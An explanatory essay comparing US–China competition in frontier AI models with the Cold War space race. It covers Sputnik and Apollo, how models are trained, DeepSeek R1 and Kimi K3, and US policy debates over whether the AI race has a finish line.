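# US–China competition in frontier AI models and the comparison with the space race

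## What the space race was and what frontier AI models are

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models. American politicians, technology executives and journalists often describe their competition as a new space race, and when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, commentators called the release a "Sputnik moment". The original space race took place during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union spent about twenty years trying to outdo each other in rockets, satellites and human spaceflight. Its best-known event was the landing of two American astronauts on the Moon in July 1969.

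### The space race

The space race grew out of the nuclear arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union had both taken German V-2 rockets and rocket engineers at the end of the Second World War, and by the mid-1950s both were building ballistic missiles powerful enough to put a small object into orbit. On 29 July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch satellites as part of an international year of geophysical research. Within a week a Soviet scientist told reporters that his country would launch one too.

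The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik 1, on 4 October 1957. It weighed 83 kilograms and could do little except send out radio beeps. The rocket that launched it was more worrying, because it was the R-7, the world's first intercontinental ballistic missile, and was powerful enough to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

President Dwight Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik raised his apprehensions "not one iota". Secret reconnaissance flights had shown that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons, but he could not say so publicly. The US Army also had a rocket, ready since 1956, that could reach orbit, and used it to launch the first American satellite in January 1958. Few in the press shared the president's calm. According to a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, nearly all Americans had heard of Sputnik within months,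 and newspapers wrote about it as a test of American prestige. It is less clear how frightened the public was. The political analyst Samuel Lubell, who studied public opinion at the time, found no evidence of panic among ordinary people, which suggests that the alarm was mainly among politicians and editors.

It was enough to change policy. In February 1958 Eisenhower authorised a military research agency, the forerunner of DARPA. On 29 July he signed the law that created NASA, the civilian space agency. Later that year Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which put federal money into schools and universities.

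On 12 April 1961, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space. That month, President John F. Kennedy asked for a space programme that "promises dramatic results in which we could win" (quoted in The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*). A Moon landing suited the request because neither country yet had a large enough rocket, so the Soviet head start mattered less. On 25 May, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back alive before the end of the decade.

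Congress funded Apollo, the Moon programme, and its annual funding rose tenfold in the first few years to a peak of about $42 billion in today's money (Dreier, 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*). NASA's own staff grew from roughly 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964, but most of the people who worked on Apollo never worked for NASA. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* gives 376,700 contractor employees in 1965, ten times as many as in 1960, and estimates that 80 to 90 percent of NASA's budget went on contracts. The government set the goal, managed the work and paid for it, while private firms built most of the machines.

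Published totals for the cost of Apollo differ. The Planetary Society, an American group that campaigns for space exploration, puts it at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), uses a NASA figure of $19.4 billion. Most of the gap comes from differences in which expenses are counted. Without ground facilities, salaries and overhead, the Planetary Society's total drops to $20.6 billion.

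NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at 4.4 percent in 1966. According to the Congressional Research Service, Apollo alone accounted for 2.2 percent of federal outlays that year and 0.4 percent of GDP. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, took the same share of GDP in its costliest year. Both projects also had a single goal that anyone could check, and the government was their only customer.

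Apollo 8 carried three astronauts around the Moon in December 1968. Apollo 11 landed Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin on the Moon on 20 July 1969, and five more landings followed, the last in December 1972.

The Soviet Union secretly tried to land a person on the Moon first, and failed. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not approve a plan to beat Apollo until 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*. The plan depended on a giant rocket, the N-1, with 30 engines in its first stage. Its designers, short of money and time, skipped ground tests of that stage. The N-1 was launched four times between February 1969 and November 1972 and failed every time. On the second attempt, on 3 July 1969, it fell back and exploded, wrecking a launch pad less than three weeks before Armstrong stepped onto the Moon.

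The Soviet Moon programme had other problems besides its late start. Military commanders controlled the money and preferred missiles to what they saw as stunts. The programme was also far less centralised than outsiders might expect of a planned economy, and less centralised than NASA's. Smithsonian magazine describes rival design bureaus that behaved like competing firms, except that the bureaus survived when they lost. When the engine designer Valentin Glushko lost the contest to power the N-1, he joined forces with another missile builder and won approval for a competing Moon rocket.

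After Apollo 11, the Soviet government denied until 1989 that it had ever been in a race, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Soviet Race to the Moon*. That December, MIT released what were probably the first Western photographs of the Soviet lunar lander. An MIT professor called the hardware perhaps the most conclusive evidence so far that there had been a race, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Raced to Land on Moon, Photos Reveal*.

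American intelligence officers knew more about the Soviet Moon programme than the public did, but their knowledge had large gaps. According to *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 4)* in The Space Review, they missed the N-1 explosion of February 1969, and their June 1969 estimate found "no evidence" of major technical difficulties in the programme. They did detect the July explosion, and satellite film developed in August showed the scorched pad. Their broad judgement that a Soviet landing was unlikely before 1972 was still sound. The article argues that this knowledge spared NASA from taking reckless risks to stay ahead, and that evidence of a real Soviet effort also helped keep Congress from cancelling Apollo when its costs rose.

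The two governments were making agreements for much of this time. The Digital Public Library of America's *The Beginnings of Cooperation* traces their cooperation to the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, which brought them close to nuclear war. In August 1963 they and the United Kingdom signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. On 20 September Kennedy proposed at the United Nations that the two countries go to the Moon together, and asked why the first flight there should be "a matter of national competition", as the JFK Library's *Address at 18th U.N. General Assembly, 20 September 1963* (1963) records. By then he had doubts about Apollo because of its cost, according to Scientific American's *The Forgotten JFK Proposal*.

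Smith (1963) wrote in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*, a news agency report from the same day, that Soviet delegates seemed delighted. Kennedy was assassinated two months later, and the joint expedition never happened. In the speech, Kennedy had also accepted a Soviet proposal to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons aboard spacecraft. That ban became part of the Outer Space Treaty, which both countries signed in January 1967, two and a half years before the first Moon landing. The treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit. It also forbids any state to claim the Moon, or any other body in space, as its territory.

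In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft and a Soviet Soyuz docked in orbit, using a system that engineers from both countries had designed together. Many historians end the space race there. By then, public funding had already shifted away from space. Political support for exploration faded once the United States had won, and NASA's share of federal spending is now about 0.36 percent, according to The Planetary Society. Axios, in *AI's global race in the dark*, calls the contest inconclusive because the Soviet Union put the first person in space, the United States reached the Moon, and neither sent people any farther for decades afterward. That is a fair description of what came after, but it understates how clear the result looked in 1969.

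### Frontier AI models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable in the world. A model that was at the frontier a year ago usually no longer is. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, translate, answer medical questions, work on mathematics and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

Each of these models is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The largest models have a trillion or more. Developers set these numbers through training, which begins with a stage called pretraining. They collect trillions of words of text and computer code, often with images, and cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. An algorithm then measures how wrong the prediction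 was and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made it better. After trillions of repetitions, the model predicts text very well. It has also learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because these help with prediction.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into this process, which engineers write in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

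training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and roughly four more to work out the corrections. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, a design called "mixture of experts", and for those models N is that smaller, active number.

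Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta released in 2024, is well behind the frontier now, but Meta published its training figures. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, can perform about 10¹⁵ such operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, the training would take about 3,000 years on a single chip and about ten weeks on 16,000 chips working together. This is why chips, and the electricity and data centres to run them, are so important to AI developers. A developer with better algorithms or cleaner data can also get more capability out of the same number of operations.

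A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers first train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be an answer key for mathematics, a set of automatic tests for software, and people or another model for conversation. Models have learned through this training to work through hard problems at length before answering. Reinforcement learning once used a tiny share of total training compute, but that share has grown a great deal since 2024.

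The finished model is a file of numbers, and the developer has to decide who gets it. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own computers and lets customers use the model through an app or a paid connection for programmers. It can watch for misuse, block some requests, change the price, or cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download, run and modify the model without asking or paying the developer, though the largest models still need expensive hardware to run. The developer cannot recall the file, and users can train away the model's safeguards. "Open-weight" is narrower than "open-source" because developers who publish weights often keep the training data and much of the training code private.

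As of late 2026, the leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, followed by Meta and xAI, which is now part of the rocket company SpaceX. All five keep their strongest models closed, though some publish the weights of weaker ones. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is a very large internet company. Moonshot and Z.ai, which make Kimi and GLM respectively, are young firms that specialise in AI. The Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their strongest models, and the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months.

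### Eight questions about the likeness

A new race could resemble the space race in some respects and differ completely in others, so the comparison is easier to judge in parts. Here are eight questions, each with its answer for the space race.

1. Did a shock change policy? It did, and fast. Within a year of Sputnik the United States had a new space agency, a new military research agency and a new law to pay for education.

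2. Is there a finish line and a prize? From May 1961 there was a finish line, because Kennedy drew one and the Soviet leadership secretly accepted it three years later. The prize was prestige, with proof of powerful rockets thrown in.

3. Who directs and pays? Governments did both. American contractors did most of the building, but on NASA's orders and with public money, while Soviet design bureaus competed for funds that the military largely controlled.

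4. Can outsiders see who leads? Only in part. Successes were public and easy to verify, but the Soviet Union hid its failures, and even the CIA missed the first N-1 explosion.

5. Does one side depend on the other's supplies? Hardly at all. Both had learned from German rockets, and after that each country built its own engines, launch sites and spacecraft.

6. Can an achievement be copied? Only slowly and at enormous expense. Soviet engineers chose a route to the Moon much like NASA's and still could not build a rocket that worked, and Apollo remains the only programme that has landed people there.

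7. What do other countries take from the contest? At first mostly an impression of which system worked better. A few also got a start in space themselves, as Canada did in 1962 when an American rocket launched its first satellite.

8. Can rivals agree on rules? They could, and while the race was still on. The test ban of 1963 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 both came before the first landing.

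## DeepSeek R1 and the "Sputnik moment" of January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. R1 was an open-weight model that worked through mathematics, science and programming problems at length before answering. OpenAI had sold a similar model, o1, since the previous autumn, but it hid most of o1's reasoning. Anyone could download R1, or use it free in DeepSeek's app and read its reasoning. Developers who used R1 through DeepSeek's paid API were charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for o1.

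Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund manager, founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. His fund, High-Flyer, which used machine learning to trade Chinese shares, paid for DeepSeek's research. The fund had also bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. DeepSeek was small, with roughly 200 employees, but it had money and experience.

Specialists had been reading DeepSeek's papers for a year. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general model it had published on 26 December 2024. V3 used the mixture-of-experts design, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces to a Google translation system of 2020, a French model of January 2024 and a DeepSeek paper of the same month. On that evidence, V3's architecture was not an "out-of-the-blue breakthrough".

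### How R1 learned to reason

Developers had usually taught models to reason by training them on worked solutions written by people. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human examples might limit what a model could discover. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, trained without these examples. The researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained V3 model, using questions with answers that a computer could check, such as mathematics and programming problems. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format, but did not grade the reasoning itself.

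For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm scored each one against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and all 16 are formatted correctly. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce the correct answers and less likely to produce the wrong ones, within limits that stop any single update from changing the model too much. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so the questions have to be ones it answers correctly only some of the time. An older and more common algorithm needs a second model, usually of similar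 size, to estimate how well an unfinished answer is going. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for that second model, which saves memory and computation.

DeepSeek ran this training for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with about 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew much longer, because longer working more often led to the right result. It began to check its own steps and try other routes, and at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often. The researchers had not given it examples of this behaviour. But V3's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so reinforcement learning probably strengthened abilities the model already partly had.

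R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. To make R1, DeepSeek started again with a few thousand readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on about 800,000 selected answers. These extra stages mostly made the model more pleasant to use. Its AIME score was 79.8 percent, barely above R1-Zero's, while its score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model answers everyday requests, rose from 24.7 to 87.6.

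The method needs a reliable checker, and the researchers acknowledged that nobody had a good one for tasks such as writing. R1 was also little better than V3 at software engineering, where tests took too long to run for large-scale training. Even so, DeepSeek had given other developers a method that OpenAI had kept to itself. This openness also differed from the secrecy of the Soviet space program, which had concealed even the name of its chief rocket designer.

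### The $5.6 million figure

Much of the alarm over R1 came from a number in the paper on its predecessor. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek counted the time that its chips had spent on V3's final training run, in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour):

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
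| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chips were 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. With that many chips, the whole run would have taken about 57 days.

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $60 million at a typical price of $30,000 each, not counting servers, networking or buildings. The total also leaves out salaries, failed runs and the earlier experiments DeepSeek used to decide what to build. Directly below the table, DeepSeek said it had excluded "prior research and ablation experiments" (tests that remove one part of a design to see what it contributes). V3's post-training also used material from an early model of the R1 family, and the table doesn't include the cost of training that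 model.

That figure also excluded the additional training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek later estimated that this cost about $294,000, again assuming $2 an hour and leaving out the cost of the research behind it.

Many commentators nonetheless set $5.6 million beside the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. That is like comparing the fuel for one Apollo launch with the budget of the whole programme. A fairer comparison is with another single training run. Meta reported 30.8 million GPU-hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which would cost about $62 million at the same $2. The rule of thumb for training compute gives a similar ratio. V3 used 37 billion parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

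6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is less than a tenth of Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵. V3 was also probably the better model.

The saving was therefore real, but Llama 3.1 was an easy model to beat on cost, because it used all of its parameters on every token. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 roughly fit the existing trend of falling costs. Amodei was a competitor and wanted stricter chip controls, but his figure fits the comparison with Llama. DeepSeek's achievement was impressive, but it had made a strong model several times more cheaply than its American rivals, which is far less than a thousandfold saving.

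### The market fall and the label

The V3 report had been public for a month, and R1 for a week, before investors reacted. By then DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17 percent, taking about $590 billion off its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors feared that if good models needed so little computing, American companies would buy fewer chips.

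People may use much more AI as it gets cheaper, and a model that reasons at length needs more computing for each answer. The fear depended on demand staying about the same as prices fell. American technology companies then raised their spending, and in July 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

The day before the fall, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on X that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". Journalists and politicians took up the phrase within hours. Andreessen had investments in AI companies and had long argued that regulation would let China take the lead, so the comparison served his interests. Trump called the release "a wake-up call for our industries", though he also said cheaper AI would be a good thing.

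The label had been applied to AI before, but with China as the country shocked. In 2018 the investor Kai-Fu Lee used it for the victories of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, which he thought had spurred China to act. AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, and the Chinese government published a national AI plan that July. Officials had started work on the plan before the match, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing a change in a country's policy to a single event.

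### How close R1 came

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). R1 scores 139.7 on it, compared with 142.7 for o1, whose full version had come out a month earlier. No other model released by then scores as high as R1, including the best from Google, Anthropic and Meta.

The top score on the scale has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a three-point gap is worth about two and a half months. R1 looks further behind if the lag is measured by when a Chinese model first matched o1's score. One of Alibaba's Qwen models did so in late July 2025, seven months after o1. Epoch AI found the same average lag for Chinese models since 2023. Both calculations are sound, but they give different answers because scores jump when new models come out. OpenAI had also announced a better model, o3, in December 2024, a month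 before R1, and it scored 147.1 when OpenAI released it in April.

There was still good reason to be surprised. In September 2024 the best Chinese model in the same data was 7.6 points behind the best American one, and four months later the gap was 3 points. But while Sputnik put the Soviet Union ahead in satellites in October 1957, R1 never took the lead in AI, so any report in January 2025 that China had overtaken the United States was wrong.

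### What Washington did

R1 prompted a much smaller response than Sputnik did, and the most prominent measures that people associate with R1 were already under way.

On 21 January, OpenAI and its partners joined Trump to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion of private money on data centres. They had been working on it for months, and construction of the first site, in Texas, had begun in 2024. On 23 January, Trump signed an order calling for an AI action plan within 180 days, and the plan was released in July 2025. His party had promised the year before to replace President Joe Biden's AI policy. Both announcements came after R1's release but before the market fall, when few people in Washington were talking about DeepSeek. Chip controls predated both announcements, and Biden had issued a sweeping extension of them a week before R1 came out.

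Some measures were clearly reactions to R1. The US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, Texas banned it from state government devices on 31 January, and members of Congress introduced a bill in February to ban it from federal devices. In an April report, a House committee called DeepSeek a threat to national security. The same month, the administration required Nvidia to get a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, then changed its mind in July. R1 gave supporters of that restriction a strong argument, but officials had already been discussing it under Biden.

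The US government did little to build new AI programmes after R1's release. In April 2025 Trump signed an order on AI education that created a task force and a student competition. In May he asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university computing research, by more than half. Congress later refused most of the cut. In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to examine foreign models as well as American ones. The closest thing to a new national programme was the Genesis Mission, announced in November, which directs the Energy Department's existing laboratories to use AI for science. Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project in his order, which provided no new money.

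R1 changed how politicians talked about Chinese AI and sped up some restrictions, but the main lines of American policy were in place before most of them had heard of DeepSeek. Some of the response to Sputnik was not new either, since officials were drafting a bill on aid to education before the Soviet launch. But after Sputnik, Congress passed new laws and funded them. As a shock to policy, R1 therefore resembles Sputnik only weakly.

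### Kimi K3 and the second alarm

A similar debate followed in mid-July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) collected the first American reactions. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, warned about regulation and said that this was "how you lose the AI race". The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, questioned why American companies were spending a trillion dollars and asked for a congressional investigation. Each saw a different problem behind the release, much as educators, generals and rocket engineers had all cited Sputnik in support of their own budgets.

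K3 immediately reminded investors of DeepSeek. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026), an analyst at the trading firm IG said that K3 had cut valuation estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by $314 billion. Neither company was listed on a stock exchange, so this figure is much less certain than Nvidia's loss in 2025. Doubts about expensive American data centres also returned, but Liu (2026), in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, found analysts who expected demand for computing to keep rising, as it had after R1.

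Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that some analysts thought Kimi K3 could cut the American lead to "weeks". K3 scored about five points below the best American model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a wider gap than R1's three points.

The government's reaction was quicker and more hostile than in 2025. According to Stan (2026), in *White House*, within a week a White House official had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and training on the outputs of American models, and Nvidia's chief executive had disagreed. At the end of July it was still unclear whether the administration would restrict Chinese models. A commentary in ChinaTechNews, *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), argued against a ban because American researchers would lose out while developers in every other country kept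 using the models.

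## The American plan for "Winning the Race" and the dispute over a finish line

Six months after R1, the Trump administration published a national AI strategy titled *Winning the Race*. Trump presented it on 23 July 2025 and said America had started the AI race and was "going to win it", according to Axios. Kennedy's goal of a Moon landing gave the space race a clear finish line, but supporters and critics of Trump's plan disagree about whether the AI race has one.

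### The race in the Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) states in its introduction that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and must win it "just like we won the space race". It argues that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The signatories were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser.

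An ecosystem here means chips, data centres, models and applications, along with the people and countries that use them. The officials wanted the United States to have the most powerful AI systems, to lead in using them, and to get its allies to build on American technology. None of these aims has a natural end, unlike the Moon landing, which only had to happen once. In a statement at the front of the plan, Trump wrote that the country must "achieve and maintain" its dominance, and the introduction sets no date or level of capability at which the race would be over.

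The officials used the race to justify many policies. Federal agencies were to find and repeal rules that held back AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when handing out federal AI money. Data centres would get exemptions from some environmental reviews, and federal land to build on. The government would try to stop power plants from closing early. Abroad, it would promote exports of American AI while enforcing chip controls on rivals more strictly, possibly by checking the location of chips after their sale. The plan also included research on how models work internally, tests of their national security risks and measures against biological weapons.

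Some of these policies follow from a race more easily than others. If computing power decides who leads, there is a good case for building power plants quickly. The plan also recommends deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from US guidelines on AI risk, and it is harder to see how that would help the United States gain on China. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, called the race "a rationalization of policy" in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026). He thought it explained little of what the United States did. Sacks gave some support to this view in May 2025, when he cited the need to win the race as a reason to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Other officials had cited the race as a reason to sell fewer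 chips abroad.

### How the race story spread

Americans began to talk about an AI race with China in 2017, after the Chinese government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon warned of a contest at least as important as the space race. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by the AI news site Transformer, covers much of the history since then and is critical of the companies involved.

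John Allen, a retired general, and Amir Husain, a technology executive, made the comparison in an early Gulf News article, *The next space race is artificial intelligence*. They recalled a warning from Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader in the years after Sputnik, that the winner of the space race would gain "total control" over the Earth. Johnson was wrong. The United States gained a great deal of prestige by winning the race to the Moon, but the Soviet Union remained a superpower for another two decades.

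Technology companies soon began citing the race to seek government money and argue against regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators in 2018 that regulation could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The military software companies Palantir and Scale AI used the Chinese threat to argue for more Pentagon spending on AI, and both won large contracts. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Companies can profit from warnings they believe, so the contracts alone don't show that the warnings were insincere.

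Under Biden, the goal of the race became more definite. In 2021 a government commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The administration restricted chip sales to China in October 2022. After ChatGPT came out the following month, some officials began to worry that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate every rival. In late 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

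An article in Transformer traces many of these ideas to a small network of think tanks, company executives and officials. Several of the think tanks received money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that worries about catastrophic risks from AI. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, so it is harder to dismiss the article as an attack by the network's opponents.

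Trump's advisers still described a race with China but changed what counted as winning it. Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American rather than Chinese technology. This definition suited Nvidia, which wanted to sell chips in China, but troubled Anthropic, which wanted tighter export controls.

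Companies cited competition with China as a reason for policymakers to adopt their recommendations. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Action Plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules on training data. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety testing, would let China take the lead. In 2025 lobbyists made a similar argument for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The idea of a race with China was popular in Congress, but the Senate voted the ban down 99 to 1.

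### The argument for a finish line

The best argument for a finish line comes from people who expect AI to take over much of the work of AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Frontier models already write software for the companies that build them. As they improve, they can do more of the research, which leads to better models that can do still more. Some researchers call an extreme version of this process an "intelligence explosion".

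A small lead could then become very important. Suppose that the amount of useful research a country's AI can do doubles at regular intervals. At any given moment, the leader's advantage would be

ratio of leader to rival = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If the amount of research AI can do doubles every twelve months, a leader six months ahead can do about 1.4 times as much as its rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead means 64 times as much. In both cases, the rival reaches each level six months later. This is a simple illustration, not a forecast, but it shows why people who expect an intelligence explosion care so much about a few months.

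The leader would have to turn this temporary advantage into a lasting one. It might gain a lasting economic lead by using AI to design better chips, materials and medicines before anyone else could. More drastically, an AI far ahead of any rival's might find the submarines that carry the other country's nuclear missiles, or design a missile defence that reliably stops those missiles. The rival would then have lost its nuclear deterrent, and catching up six months later might not help.

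Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, applies a milder form of this argument to policy and describes two possible scenarios for that year. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. Most of the world uses American AI, and democracies write the rules. In the second, the United States has left the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China has put them to use faster, and cheap Chinese data centres serve much of the developing world.

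The lead grows in the first scenario because of computing power. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, which then get more out of every chip. Anthropic expects this cycle to speed up as models do more of the research, but doesn't measure how much they have sped it up so far. To show what a lead is worth, it cites Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners that April. Firefox's developers used the model to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as they had averaged in 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had had such a model first, Beijing would have gained a new way into American infrastructure.

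Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the restrictions it recommends. It also rejects the idea of a finish line, describing the competition as "an ongoing contest for advantage". Yet it calls 2026 a possible "breakaway opportunity" and says the United States could "lock in" a lead. That is close to a finish line in practice, because after a certain point China would struggle to recover.

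### Thresholds, copying and the nuclear monopoly

There is no agreement on where the finish line would be. Edelman said in the Brookings podcast that no memo would arrive on the day someone reached AGI, and that arguably a form of it existed already. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers collectively gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. This disagreement matters less for the military argument, because an AI that could find every missile submarine would be dangerous whatever people called it. But without an agreed threshold, neither government could easily tell that the race was over, and both would have a reason to keep going.

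The claim that AI will speed up AI research is stronger now than when Aschenbrenner wrote. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages may already be visible in coding agents' work for developers. It is less clear how far the process can go. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published in May, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) expect diminishing returns, with progress eventually limited by chips, factories and electricity. Progress has sped up during 2026, so any diminishing returns have yet to slow the leading developers. Their point about factories is more convincing, since an AI can design a chip plant much faster than anyone can build one.

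Arbel and Tokson are more persuasive when they argue that faster American progress also speeds up China's, because rivals can copy it. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept its methods for o1 private, but the model's release in September 2024 showed that long reasoning worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Spies could shorten the delay further, because developers keep their models in networked data centres that are easier to break into than a nuclear weapons laboratory.

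Rivals have failed to copy some technologies for decades, as Arbel and Tokson acknowledge. Stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines are two examples, and both depend on manufacturing skill that is hard to put in writing. AI methods spread more easily, through published papers, employees who change jobs and the models themselves. But they spread more slowly when a developer gives a model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or keeps it for its own use. Copying has kept Chinese developers within months of the frontier, but that might no longer be close enough if the doubling time fell to a month.

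A country also has to put its AI to use before it gains much from it. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Factories, hospitals and armies take longer to put AI to use than software does, since a country can use a newly discovered security flaw almost immediately. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that AI will give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. He wants the United States to build more power plants and factories and to help companies and workers use AI.

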